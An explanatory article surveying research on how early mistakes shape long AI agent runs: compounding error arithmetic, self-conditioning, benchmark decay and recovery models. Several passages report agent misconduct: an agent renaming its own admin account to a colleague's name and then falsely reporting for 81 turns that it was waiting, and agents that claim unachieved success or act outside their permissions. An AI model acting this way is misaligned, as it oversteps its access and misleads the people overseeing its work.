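# Early mishaps and path dependence in long AI agent runs

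## What an early mishap is and how a run can depend on it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next, and on a long task it may repeat this loop hundreds of times. Each choice builds on the results of earlier ones, so a small mistake near the start, or a server that happened to be down at the wrong moment, can shape much of what follows. How strongly it does so matters both to people who build agents and to people who evaluate them. When an agent ends up doing something harmful, the cause may be how it tends to act, or an early mishap that most agents would have handled no better.

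### The parts of a run

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first step to the last. It is called an episode or trajectory in many papers. A step is one turn of the run and consists of the model's reasoning, the action it picks and whatever the environment returns.

On its own, a model only takes in text and produces more text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that builds the model's context, calls its tools, tracks state and schedules checks and recovery. The context is the text the model reads before each step. It includes the instructions and the log of earlier actions and results, perhaps summarized where the log has grown too long. Tools, such as a terminal or a browser, let the model's text have effects. The environment state is everything those tools can read or change, including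 files, databases, accounts and other people's inboxes. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts in its context.

A model's performance depends heavily on its harness. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of the tasks in one harness and 40% in another. Results about how a model handles trouble therefore nearly always describe that model in a particular harness.

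Two runs by the same agent on the same task can also differ, because models usually generate text with some randomness and environments vary. For example, a page may load slowly or a download may time out.

### Errors, mishaps and failures

An error is a wrong step. A mishap is anything that puts a run in a worse state early on, whether or not the agent caused it. A failure is a bad final outcome. Each can easily occur without the others, though people often confuse them.

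*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 3,100 runs across web, operating-system, robotics and database tasks, describes a simulated robot that drops a block because its gripper fails at random. The drop is a mishap but nobody's error. It is also a misfortune, meaning a mishap the agent could not have avoided on the evidence it had. The agent then makes an error by continuing with its plan without checking where the block went. The run fails only if the block is still in the wrong place at the end. An error can also occur without causing a mishap, as when the shell rejects a mistyped command and changes nothing.

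Some failures end with a step that no agent took. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

What counts as a failure depends on what one asks of the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues separate finishing the task from finishing it within the rules, and both from stopping safely, where the agent abstains or hands over to a person. A botched tool call that the agent later fixes does no harm to any of these. An unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure even if the final answer is perfect. (Their own vocabulary comes from the older field of dependable computing, where an "error" is a deviation in the system's state. Their errors are thus closer to mishaps in the sense above.)

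### Path dependence and what carries it

Let *V*(*s*, *t*) be the chance that a run succeeds, given that it is in state *s* at step *t*. The run is path-dependent at step *t* if *V*(*s*, *t*) and *V*(*s′*, *t*) differ for some pair of states that the agent could have reached by then on the same task. The state must include everything that can affect the rest of the run: the context, the environment, and the remaining budget of steps or money.

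By this definition almost every run is path-dependent, since an agent that has done half the work is more likely to succeed than one that has done none. The size of the gap in the chance of success and how long it lasts are more interesting. Suppose an agent at step 10 has a 70% chance of success from a clean state and a 30% chance after misreading an instruction, so the misreading lowers its chance by 40 percentage points. If the agent that misread the instruction is back to 68% by step 15, the run did depend on the mistake, but only briefly.

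The comparison needs to be between runs on the same task, because hard tasks produce both more early errors and more failures. Across different tasks, early errors would correlate with failure even if no early error affected an outcome.

The past reaches later steps through the text in the context, through the agent's beliefs and plan, and through changes to the outside world.

An early mishap most obviously persists as text. A wrong command and its output stay in the log, and the model reads them again at each later step. Some researchers think this rereading is itself harmful, because a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. They call this tendency self-conditioning. Summaries create a different risk, because they can keep a conclusion and drop the evidence against it.

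An agent's beliefs, meaning whatever its later reasoning takes as given, are harder to see. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It tried to use `sudo`, the command that grants administrator rights, but the shell could not find the program. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. It built the folder somewhere else, carefully set the owners and access rules, and checked them. These steps made sense given that belief, but the folder was in the wrong place. Nothing in the log was corrupt, but a stored item can be intact and still be wrong, as Wang, Wen and colleagues point out.

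An agent's actions can also change the world, sometimes irreversibly. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a database backup before it has finished moving the data. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The damage came from the renaming and the misdirected message, the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent.

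Rewinding the agent to an earlier checkpoint would not restore the account's name. It can also make things worse, because the restored agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through. Ordinary software guards against this by tagging each request so that the receiver can discard duplicates, but a model writes its request anew each time, and the new wording may not match the old tag.

Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain, but it suggests that beliefs and plans are a major way an early mishap affects the rest of a run.

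### The baseline arithmetic

Discussion of long runs usually starts from one line of arithmetic. Suppose each step has a chance *e* of going fatally wrong, whatever happened before it. The chance that all *n* steps go well is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 1%, an agent has a 90% chance of getting through 10 steps, a 37% chance of getting through 100, and a less than 1% chance of getting through 500. The chance falls to 50% at about 69 steps. Cutting *e* to 0.1% moves that point to about 693 steps, so a tenfold reduction in *e* allows runs roughly ten times as long.

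Wang, Bai and colleagues make the same point in words, writing that even a small error rate per step compounds across dependent steps. Their example, though, shows a steeper drop than the formula predicts. They describe a robotics agent that reliably makes single moves but fails completely once a task needs three in a row. An agent that managed each move 95% of the time, independently, would still finish all three 86% of the time, so something other than multiplied error rates must contribute to the failure.

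The formula assumes that errors are independent of one another and that none can be repaired. If no error can be repaired, a run fails at its first error, however many more follow. Errors that cause further errors therefore change the odds of success only where recovery is possible. They can also distort estimates of *e*. If *e* is estimated by counting every wrong step in every run, the count will include errors that followed from earlier ones. The estimate will then overstate the chance that a run with no errors so far will make one, and the formula will predict too few successes.

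The number of steps is also ambiguous. Wang, Bai and colleagues measure a task's length by the fewest effective actions that could complete it. Finding and buying a pair of headphones within a budget takes eight by this count, but an agent that keeps making mistakes may take fifty. Long runs fail more often partly because agents take more steps when they are failing.

### A run that went wrong at step 2

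One run in the collection of Zhao and colleagues departs far from both assumptions. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository (a folder whose history the program git records) and commit the result.

At step 2 the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent in the same folder, probably because the search found no repository. In that case, a command of this form falls back on the current folder, and moving into the current folder succeeds without any message. The agent took the lack of output to mean that it had reached the repository. Zhao and colleagues mark this as the decisive error, meaning the one that, in hindsight, determined the run's failure.

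By step 6, the agent was setting up a branch and starting on the site, still in the wrong folder. The annotators marked this step as lock-in, the point after which they observed no correct recovery. The agent then wrote pages for 16 steps without getting an error message. At step 23, it tried to stage its work for the commit, and the command failed because the folder was not a git repository. This was the first visible sign of trouble, 21 steps after the decisive error and 17 after lock-in.

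The agent could have avoided all of this, so it was not bad luck. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the problem at step 3. The errors in this run were far from independent, since sixteen steps of apparently competent work were all misplaced for a single reason. An annotator could fairly count one error or more than a dozen. The problem was also easy to fix. Before step 6 it would have taken a command or two, and even at step 23 moving the finished pages into the repository looks like a modest job. Zhao and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that the agent did not recover, without claiming that it could not have. They also chose this case because the delay between the decisive error and its first visible sign was especially long. In their failed runs generally, that delay tends to be about ten steps.

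### What the standard measures capture

Most figures on long tasks cover only outcomes, not what happened during the run. The best known is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

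In that first paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, the update finds that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Horizons this long are hard to measure precisely. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours early in 2026, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test suite held few very long tasks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

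Pass^*k*, the chance that *k* separate runs at the same task all succeed, is a stricter measure than the average success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for a GPT-5 agent on tasks near its horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, pass^8 across all three groups would be about 33%. If runs at every task had a 50% chance, the average would be the same 50%, but pass^8 would be 0.4%. Luck within a run, including early mishaps, could have changed the outcome mainly on the mixed third.

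### Where researchers disagree

Suppose a week-long task takes an agent 500 steps. To finish it half the time, the agent must average no more than about one error that ruins the run per 700 steps. It could do that by rarely making errors or by making many and fixing nearly all of them, and its time horizon would be the same either way. Researchers differ on whether avoiding errors or repairing them matters more. Wang, Bai and colleagues stress that errors compound, while Kwa and colleagues credit the growth of time horizons partly to models' ability to adapt to mistakes.

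This dispute leads to several others. Many failed runs contain early mistakes, but these may have caused the failure or may only be signs that the task was too hard for the agent. The risk of failure might rise during a run as damage accumulates, or fall as the fragile runs drop out. It is also unclear how much outcomes will differ when different agents inherit exactly the same error.

The questions about safety are harder still. After a run goes wrong, some agents report a success they did not achieve or act outside their permissions, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the agent and how much to its situation. They also disagree about whether training or a better harness can make agents recover more often, and about what evidence beyond a single bad run an evaluator would need to tell an unlucky agent from one disposed to misbehave.

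## The case that early errors multiply

The baseline formula gives every step the same chance of going wrong. If early errors multiply, that chance rises during a run because each error makes another more likely. Agents should then do worse on long tasks than would be expected from their results on short ones.

The view is strongest if some errors are survivable, since further errors matter only in a run that could still succeed. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.5% chance of ruining the run and a 2% chance of a slip that is harmless in itself. After the first slip, the chance of ruin rises to 2% for every later step. This agent finishes about 94% of 10-step tasks. Raising that rate to the tenth power predicts 53% success on 100-step tasks, but the agent's true success rate is 29%.

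### Imitators in unfamiliar states

The idea that early errors multiply is older than language models. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices, such as a driver's steering. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed a weakness of this method, which is that the program's own actions determine what it sees next. If a program trained this way to drive drifts towards the edge of the road, it sees views that are rare in a good driver's recordings, and it may not have learned how to steer back.

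Let ε be the imitator's error rate in the situations the expert meets, and let a run last *T* steps, each costing at most 1. The chance that the imitator ever leaves the expert's path is at most *T*ε. Once off the path it may do badly at every remaining step, and there are at most *T* of those. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

*T* × *T*ε = *T*²ε

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a case where mistakes do accumulate this fast. A program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it must predict from its own previous output. With ε at 1%, their formula gives an average of about 0.5 mistakes over 10 steps and about 29 over 100, compared with 0.1 and 1 if errors were independent.

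The *T*² bound applies to the total cost, whereas the chance of a flawless run falls by at most *T*ε. Ross and colleagues also show that the cost grows only in proportion to *T* if the imitator has a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to and the expert could recover from the imitator's mistakes within a few steps. Their training method, DAgger, aims to lower that error rate by asking the expert what to do in states the imitator has reached.

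Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that quadratic growth is not inevitable even without such extra help. The earlier bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues asked how much cost is left after training on *n* recorded runs. Their imitator uses one set of parameters for all steps and trains with log loss, which penalises it according to how little probability it gave the expert's action. These penalties add up to a penalty for the whole run, so training bears directly on the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in it. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is at most of order

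*H* log|Π| / *n*

where *H* is the length of the run and |Π| the number of policies the imitator can choose from. Doubling the length now doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it. If the total reward is capped however long the run is, as with a single point for finishing, length drops out altogether. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator do worse.

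The result requires that the imitator be able to represent the expert's policy. If each step has separate parameters, error again grows with the square of the number of steps. This growth can also be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are recoverable. Developers train language models with log loss and shared parameters, but the training text comes from writers whose choices vary, and developers often add reinforcement learning, which is not imitation. The theory therefore doesn't establish how a language-model agent behaves after a mistake.

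### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of this argument about language models in 2023. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun let *e* be the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The baseline formula then gives the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct. Training can shrink *e*, but the chance of a correct answer still goes to zero as *n* grows. LeCun was still calling such models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

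This argument assumes that errors are independent and permanent, not that one error causes another. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it may not apply to a system that can recover from errors.

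The definition of *e* assumes that errors are permanent, which is easy to miss. If a model writes a wrong line of a proof but then corrects it and reaches a correct answer, the wrong line did not leave the tree. Only errors that the model never repairs count towards *e*, and they may be far rarer than visible mistakes.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's errors lead to more errors. Their task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it receives a word and must look up the number, add it to a running total and report the result. A turn counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake isn't counted again on later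 turns.

The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, compared with 86% for a model with a constant accuracy of 99%. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

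The longer context alone might explain that fall. To separate the effect of length from that of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length accounted for some of the fall. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. They suggest this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

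Larger models kept going for more turns. The largest tested, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. In the latest version of the paper, the abstract and main text say that a larger model does not reduce self-conditioning, but a figure caption says that it increases self-conditioning. The weaker claim seems safer, partly because a model that scores nearly 100% on an error-free history has more accuracy to lose.

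Thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had trained to reason before each answer. With thinking enabled, they were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results and filled up the context sooner. Sinha and colleagues think the training may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern, or that dropping old reasoning from the context may have let them treat each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which is safe in this task because the context still holds every word needed to recompute the total. An agent that has deleted a file, however, has to take the deletion into account.

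A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in context, also helped Gemma 3 12B stay accurate for longer, and smaller windows worked better. This relies on a special feature of the task, which is that the model needs only the last total and the next word.

Sinha and colleagues looked for evidence of self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) resembled it. In most of these runs, the agent repeated a mistake or built on its own misjudgement. These cases show that the pattern is common among failures, but not how many of the runs would have succeeded without the earlier mistake.

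### Carrying an error and making a new one

A wrong total can persist without making the next addition harder. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated the persistence of an error from its effect on later steps. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to copy a code, add two numbers and raise a counter by one. If it had already seen the code, it had to flag the record as a duplicate instead.

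Over 20 runs, the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up experiment, Serval raised the counter in the model's own record to 10 above its true value at about step 100 of each run. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Its increments were still correct, so the planted error persisted without causing a new kind of error. When Serval put the true value before each message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

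Irrelevant text did more damage. When a block of it came before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, and more than 60% of the lines then had a wrong count. Local processing (copying and adding for the current record) showed no clear change. Its error rate was 0.58% per step with the block and 0.77% without, though a modest effect can't be ruled out. How much a disturbance matters thus depends on what the agent has to carry forward. Only errors in the count spread to all later lines, because the sums here aren't carried forward.

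### Planted errors and a model's own

Several studies find a similar pull in other settings. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers. If a question has three wrong options and one has been planted, a third of wrong choices would match it by chance. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) had small models write programs and try again after failing. Seeing their failed program lowered scores by up to 6.1 percentage points compared with retrying without seeing it, while seeing solved programs for other tasks did not lower scores. The drop disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter model, so the effect does not persist in larger models on every task.

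*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small agents whose tool call had just failed. Having the failed call in the record made them more likely to repeat it. Quoting the call again in the error message roughly doubled that likelihood, while rewriting the message made almost no difference. The models seem to have responded more to the text of the call than to the information that it had failed.

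It is less clear that planted errors show what happens after a model's own errors. A planted mistake is often one the model would not have made, so the context can make it much more likely, whereas a model's own mistake was likely to begin with. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that models repeated such likely mistakes less often when the failed move was kept in the record than when it was deleted, though repetition was still common. On this evidence, tests with planted errors can overstate the harm of keeping errors in the record. They can even suggest that keeping a model's own likely errors makes repetition more likely when it actually makes it less likely.

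Sinha and colleagues' histories also were not tied to an environment that an error could change. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) raises this objection and finds that removing an error from the record can make things worse if the error's effects remain. Dropping old steps with a sliding window is harmless when the task is adding numbers, but it might erase an agent's only evidence that it moved a file.

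### Conversations that take a wrong turn

In conversations, models make early mistakes without anyone planting them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as writing a function or solving a word problem into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when models received the full instruction at once. The models often guessed at missing details, offered a complete answer too early and kept relying on it after learning more.

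Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best-case score, measured at the 90th percentile of repeated conversations about the same task, fell by 16%. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points, so the same model could do well or badly on the same task depending on how the conversation had gone. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still had a gap of around 30 points when randomness was set to zero for both model and user.

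On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 91% when it received all the pieces in one message and 59% when they arrived one by one. When the user ended the piecemeal conversation by restating everything, GPT-4o averaged 77%. It then had the same information as in the single message, so the earlier conversation lowered its score by about 14 points. That drop includes the effect of extra length, but the models' tendency to build on their earlier wrong answers suggests that errors contributed.

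The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others, perhaps because they wrote longer answers containing more assumptions. In the running-sum task, thinking helped models ignore bad arithmetic, but it may not help when they have misunderstood what the user wants.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the whole drop to that misunderstanding. They argue that the models have the ability, but users' partial instructions leave a gap between what the users mean and what the model takes them to mean. A method they designed to address this gap recovered much of the lost performance. If they are right, an early mishap still affects the rest of the conversation, but through a wrong belief about the task rather than a general tendency to err.

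### Two studies of decay

If errors multiply, success should fall faster with length than the baseline formula predicts. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report this pattern in 23,392 runs by ten open-weight models. Their 396 tasks would take a person anywhere from five minutes or less to more than two hours. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating the long tasks as four times as long, they predicted that its success rate on those would be 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, but it was 22.2%. They attribute the difference to correlated errors, in which an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis persists in it.

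Qwen3 30B turns out to be unusual. Applying the same rule to all ten models gives a different picture:

| Model | Short tasks | Predicted on long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
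| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight models did better than predicted, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Average success also did not drop from the long tasks (50.5%) to the very long ones (52.1%). The factor of four is uncertain too. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25.

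In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks with a known number of dependent steps. Across 10,664 runs, average step accuracy on long tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. Mittal concludes that the hazard, the chance of failing at a given point if the run has not already failed, rises as a run goes on.

That conclusion depends on how steps are scored, which Mittal does not define. If a step counts as wrong whenever the current balance is wrong, one early mistake can lower the score at every later step, as it would for Serval's counter. Step accuracy would then fall within runs even if the chance of a new mistake stayed constant. Mittal also finds that the constant-hazard formula fits success better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This is compatible with falling step accuracy if few agents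 recover from a first error, because later errors then lower step accuracy but not the chance of success.

Some of the projections are hard to reconcile with the formula. Mittal gives a mean step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The 42% figure could come from averaging separate projections for different models and tasks, but then it would not describe an agent with a reliability of 0.61.

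Mittal also found that shortening the context made success fall faster with length, the opposite of what Sinha and colleagues saw with their sliding window. According to Mittal, the shortening removed earlier reasoning that the models still needed.

### Harder tasks or harder steps

Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the baseline too low. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the short tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, for an average of 75%. If every task becomes four times as long, the formula gives 100% on the first half and about 6% on the second, for an average of 53%. Raising the overall 75% to the fourth power gives only 32%. Most results in the table are above the prediction, but this doesn't show that errors are independent, because the mix of easy and hard tasks could hide some multiplication of errors.

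A result below the prediction is more informative, because uneven difficulty would raise results above it. It suggests that the chance of a fatal error per step is higher on long tasks. But the steps in long tasks may simply be harder. Khanal and colleagues' short programming tasks include fixing a single function, while their long ones include adding a login system across many parts of a program. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones, which they interpret as a sign of correlated errors. These early failures could equally mean that the very long tasks were harder from the start.

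Combining simple tasks can also make each of them harder. When Wang, Bai and colleagues joined several jobs into one, the agent also had to switch between them and check that one had not disturbed another. On longer tasks, a larger share of failures came from bad plans and forgotten constraints. In Serval's ledger, duplicate-flagging errors became about six times as frequent after step 200, even though Serval counted only the first such error in each run. The model missed codes from much further back and increasingly flagged new codes as duplicates, but it was no worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier.

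One of Mittal's tasks comes closer to keeping the steps equally hard. The agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one node to learn the next, so each hop requires the same operation. Qwen2.5-72B reached the target in 87% of runs with eight hops. If every hop were equally reliable, it would succeed in 76% of runs with sixteen, but it managed only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, against a prediction of 45%. Judging by the percentages, each figure appears to come from only about 15 runs, but the first gap is too large to put down to chance. Performance got worse as these runs went on, which could be due to the agent's own earlier errors, the growing record or the difficulty of keeping count of the hops. Mittal varied the context only in the other tasks, so this one can't separate those causes.

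## The case that recovery matters more than error

An agent that keeps making errors can still succeed if it repairs most of them. Professional programmers make mistakes all day, and their software mostly works because compilers, tests and colleagues catch them in time. On this view, good runs differ from bad ones in whether something catches the errors before they do lasting damage.

Ordinary computing already depends on recovering from errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that computers lose and flip bits all the time, but error correction lets engineers treat them as if they didn't. Agents can also tolerate some damage. Rubey and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, corrupted two random bits in a model's weights in each of 4,300 agent runs. According to a summary by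 Wang, Wen and colleagues, the agents often recovered and finished the task, though less efficiently.

### A model of contamination and recovery

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, and a contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r*, fails for good with probability *b*, or otherwise stays contaminated. Recovery here means only that the agent undoes the damage, not that it finishes the task.

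Let *c* be the chance that a run is clean after some number of steps and *x* the chance that it is contaminated. One step later, these chances are

*c*′ = (1 − *q*)*c* + *rx*

*x*′ = *qc* + (1 − *r* − *b*)*x*

A run starts clean, so *c* = 1 and *x* = 0. Its chance of surviving any number of steps is *c* + *x* at that point. With the illustrative values *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, the equations give these results after 100 steps:

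| *r* | Errors the agent eventually repairs | Runs that have not failed | Runs that are clean |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 64% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 77% | 73% |

Raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 increases survival from 11% to 77%, even though the agent is no less likely to make an error at a clean step. Only 5% of runs get through 100 steps without an error, so at *r* = 0.5 about 94% of the surviving runs contain at least one.

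The model also shows how recovery changes the baseline formula. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the odds are *r* to *b*. A share *b*/(*r* + *b*) of errors thus turns out to be fatal, and the rate of fatal errors per clean step is

*q* × *b*/(*r* + *b*)

At *r* = 0.5 this is about 0.27%. Using that as *e* in the baseline formula gives 76% survival over 100 steps, close to the model's 77%, so the formula still roughly works if *e* counts only unrepaired errors.

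Wang, Wen and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in their model depends mainly on *r*. That is true when *r* starts near zero, but much less so once *r* is higher. Starting from *r* = 0.25, doubling *r* raises survival from 64% to 77%, while halving either *q* or *b* raises it to 79%. Once an agent repairs most of its errors, avoiding errors, repairing them and limiting their damage improve survival by about the same amount. The case for recovery must then rest on *r* being easier to improve than *q*, which can't be inferred from the model.

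The model also assumes that *r* stays constant, however long a run has been contaminated. Some figures cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues suggest otherwise. When GPT-4 edited files in a harness called SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one had failed. Recovery was still common, and the success rate may have dropped partly because the harder edits were the ones that failed first.

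### Where recovery comes from

To recover, an agent has to notice that something is wrong and be able to fix it. The environment often helps it notice, for example through a failed test or a traceback, the report a program prints when it crashes.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They count an agent as recovered if it solves the task despite a mistake. Recovery depended on the task and its feedback, not on the harness. Agents fixing software often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment exposed what they had overlooked. Noticing an error wasn't enough to recover from it, since agents working in a terminal more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck.

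Feedback also helps less when the error looks plausible. In Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents flagged a tool fault in 91% of trials when the fault produced an explicit error, but in only 59% when it produced a believable wrong value.

Explicit reasoning can also raise *r*. In the running-sum experiments, thinking kept a model's earlier wrong answers from lowering its accuracy. But rereading an answer gives a model no new evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that models asked to correct themselves without outside help sometimes fail to improve or even get worse. Self-correction works better when the model gets feedback or answers independent questions about its own claims.

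A separate verifier can supply that outside view. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, to find the first mistake in a run. They then had agents attempt each task several times and used Scout to choose the best attempt. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. A verifier can therefore be useful, but these results don't show that it raises *r*, because Scout only chose among finished runs. Finding the first mistake is also hard. Rahman and colleagues tested six much larger models, and the best found it in fewer than a third of runs.

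Human checking has its own limits. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues (2026) found that participants felt confident while missing silent defects. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe the participants as running generic checks that were not designed to expose the problem.

Redundancy, meaning more than one route to the right answer, can help even when nobody knows where the error is. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Jinhao Zhou and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between cooperating agents. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53% of their tasks, while teams arranged in a chain or under a manager completed about 3%. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, the teams without a hierarchy did better because the evidence could get through by another path.

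### A million steps without an error

The most dramatic use of redundancy so far is MAKER, a system by Meyerson and colleagues. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models of the time usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

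MAKER uses a fresh language model call for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model must return the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. No prompt contains the long history of earlier moves, so confusion can't build up in the context.

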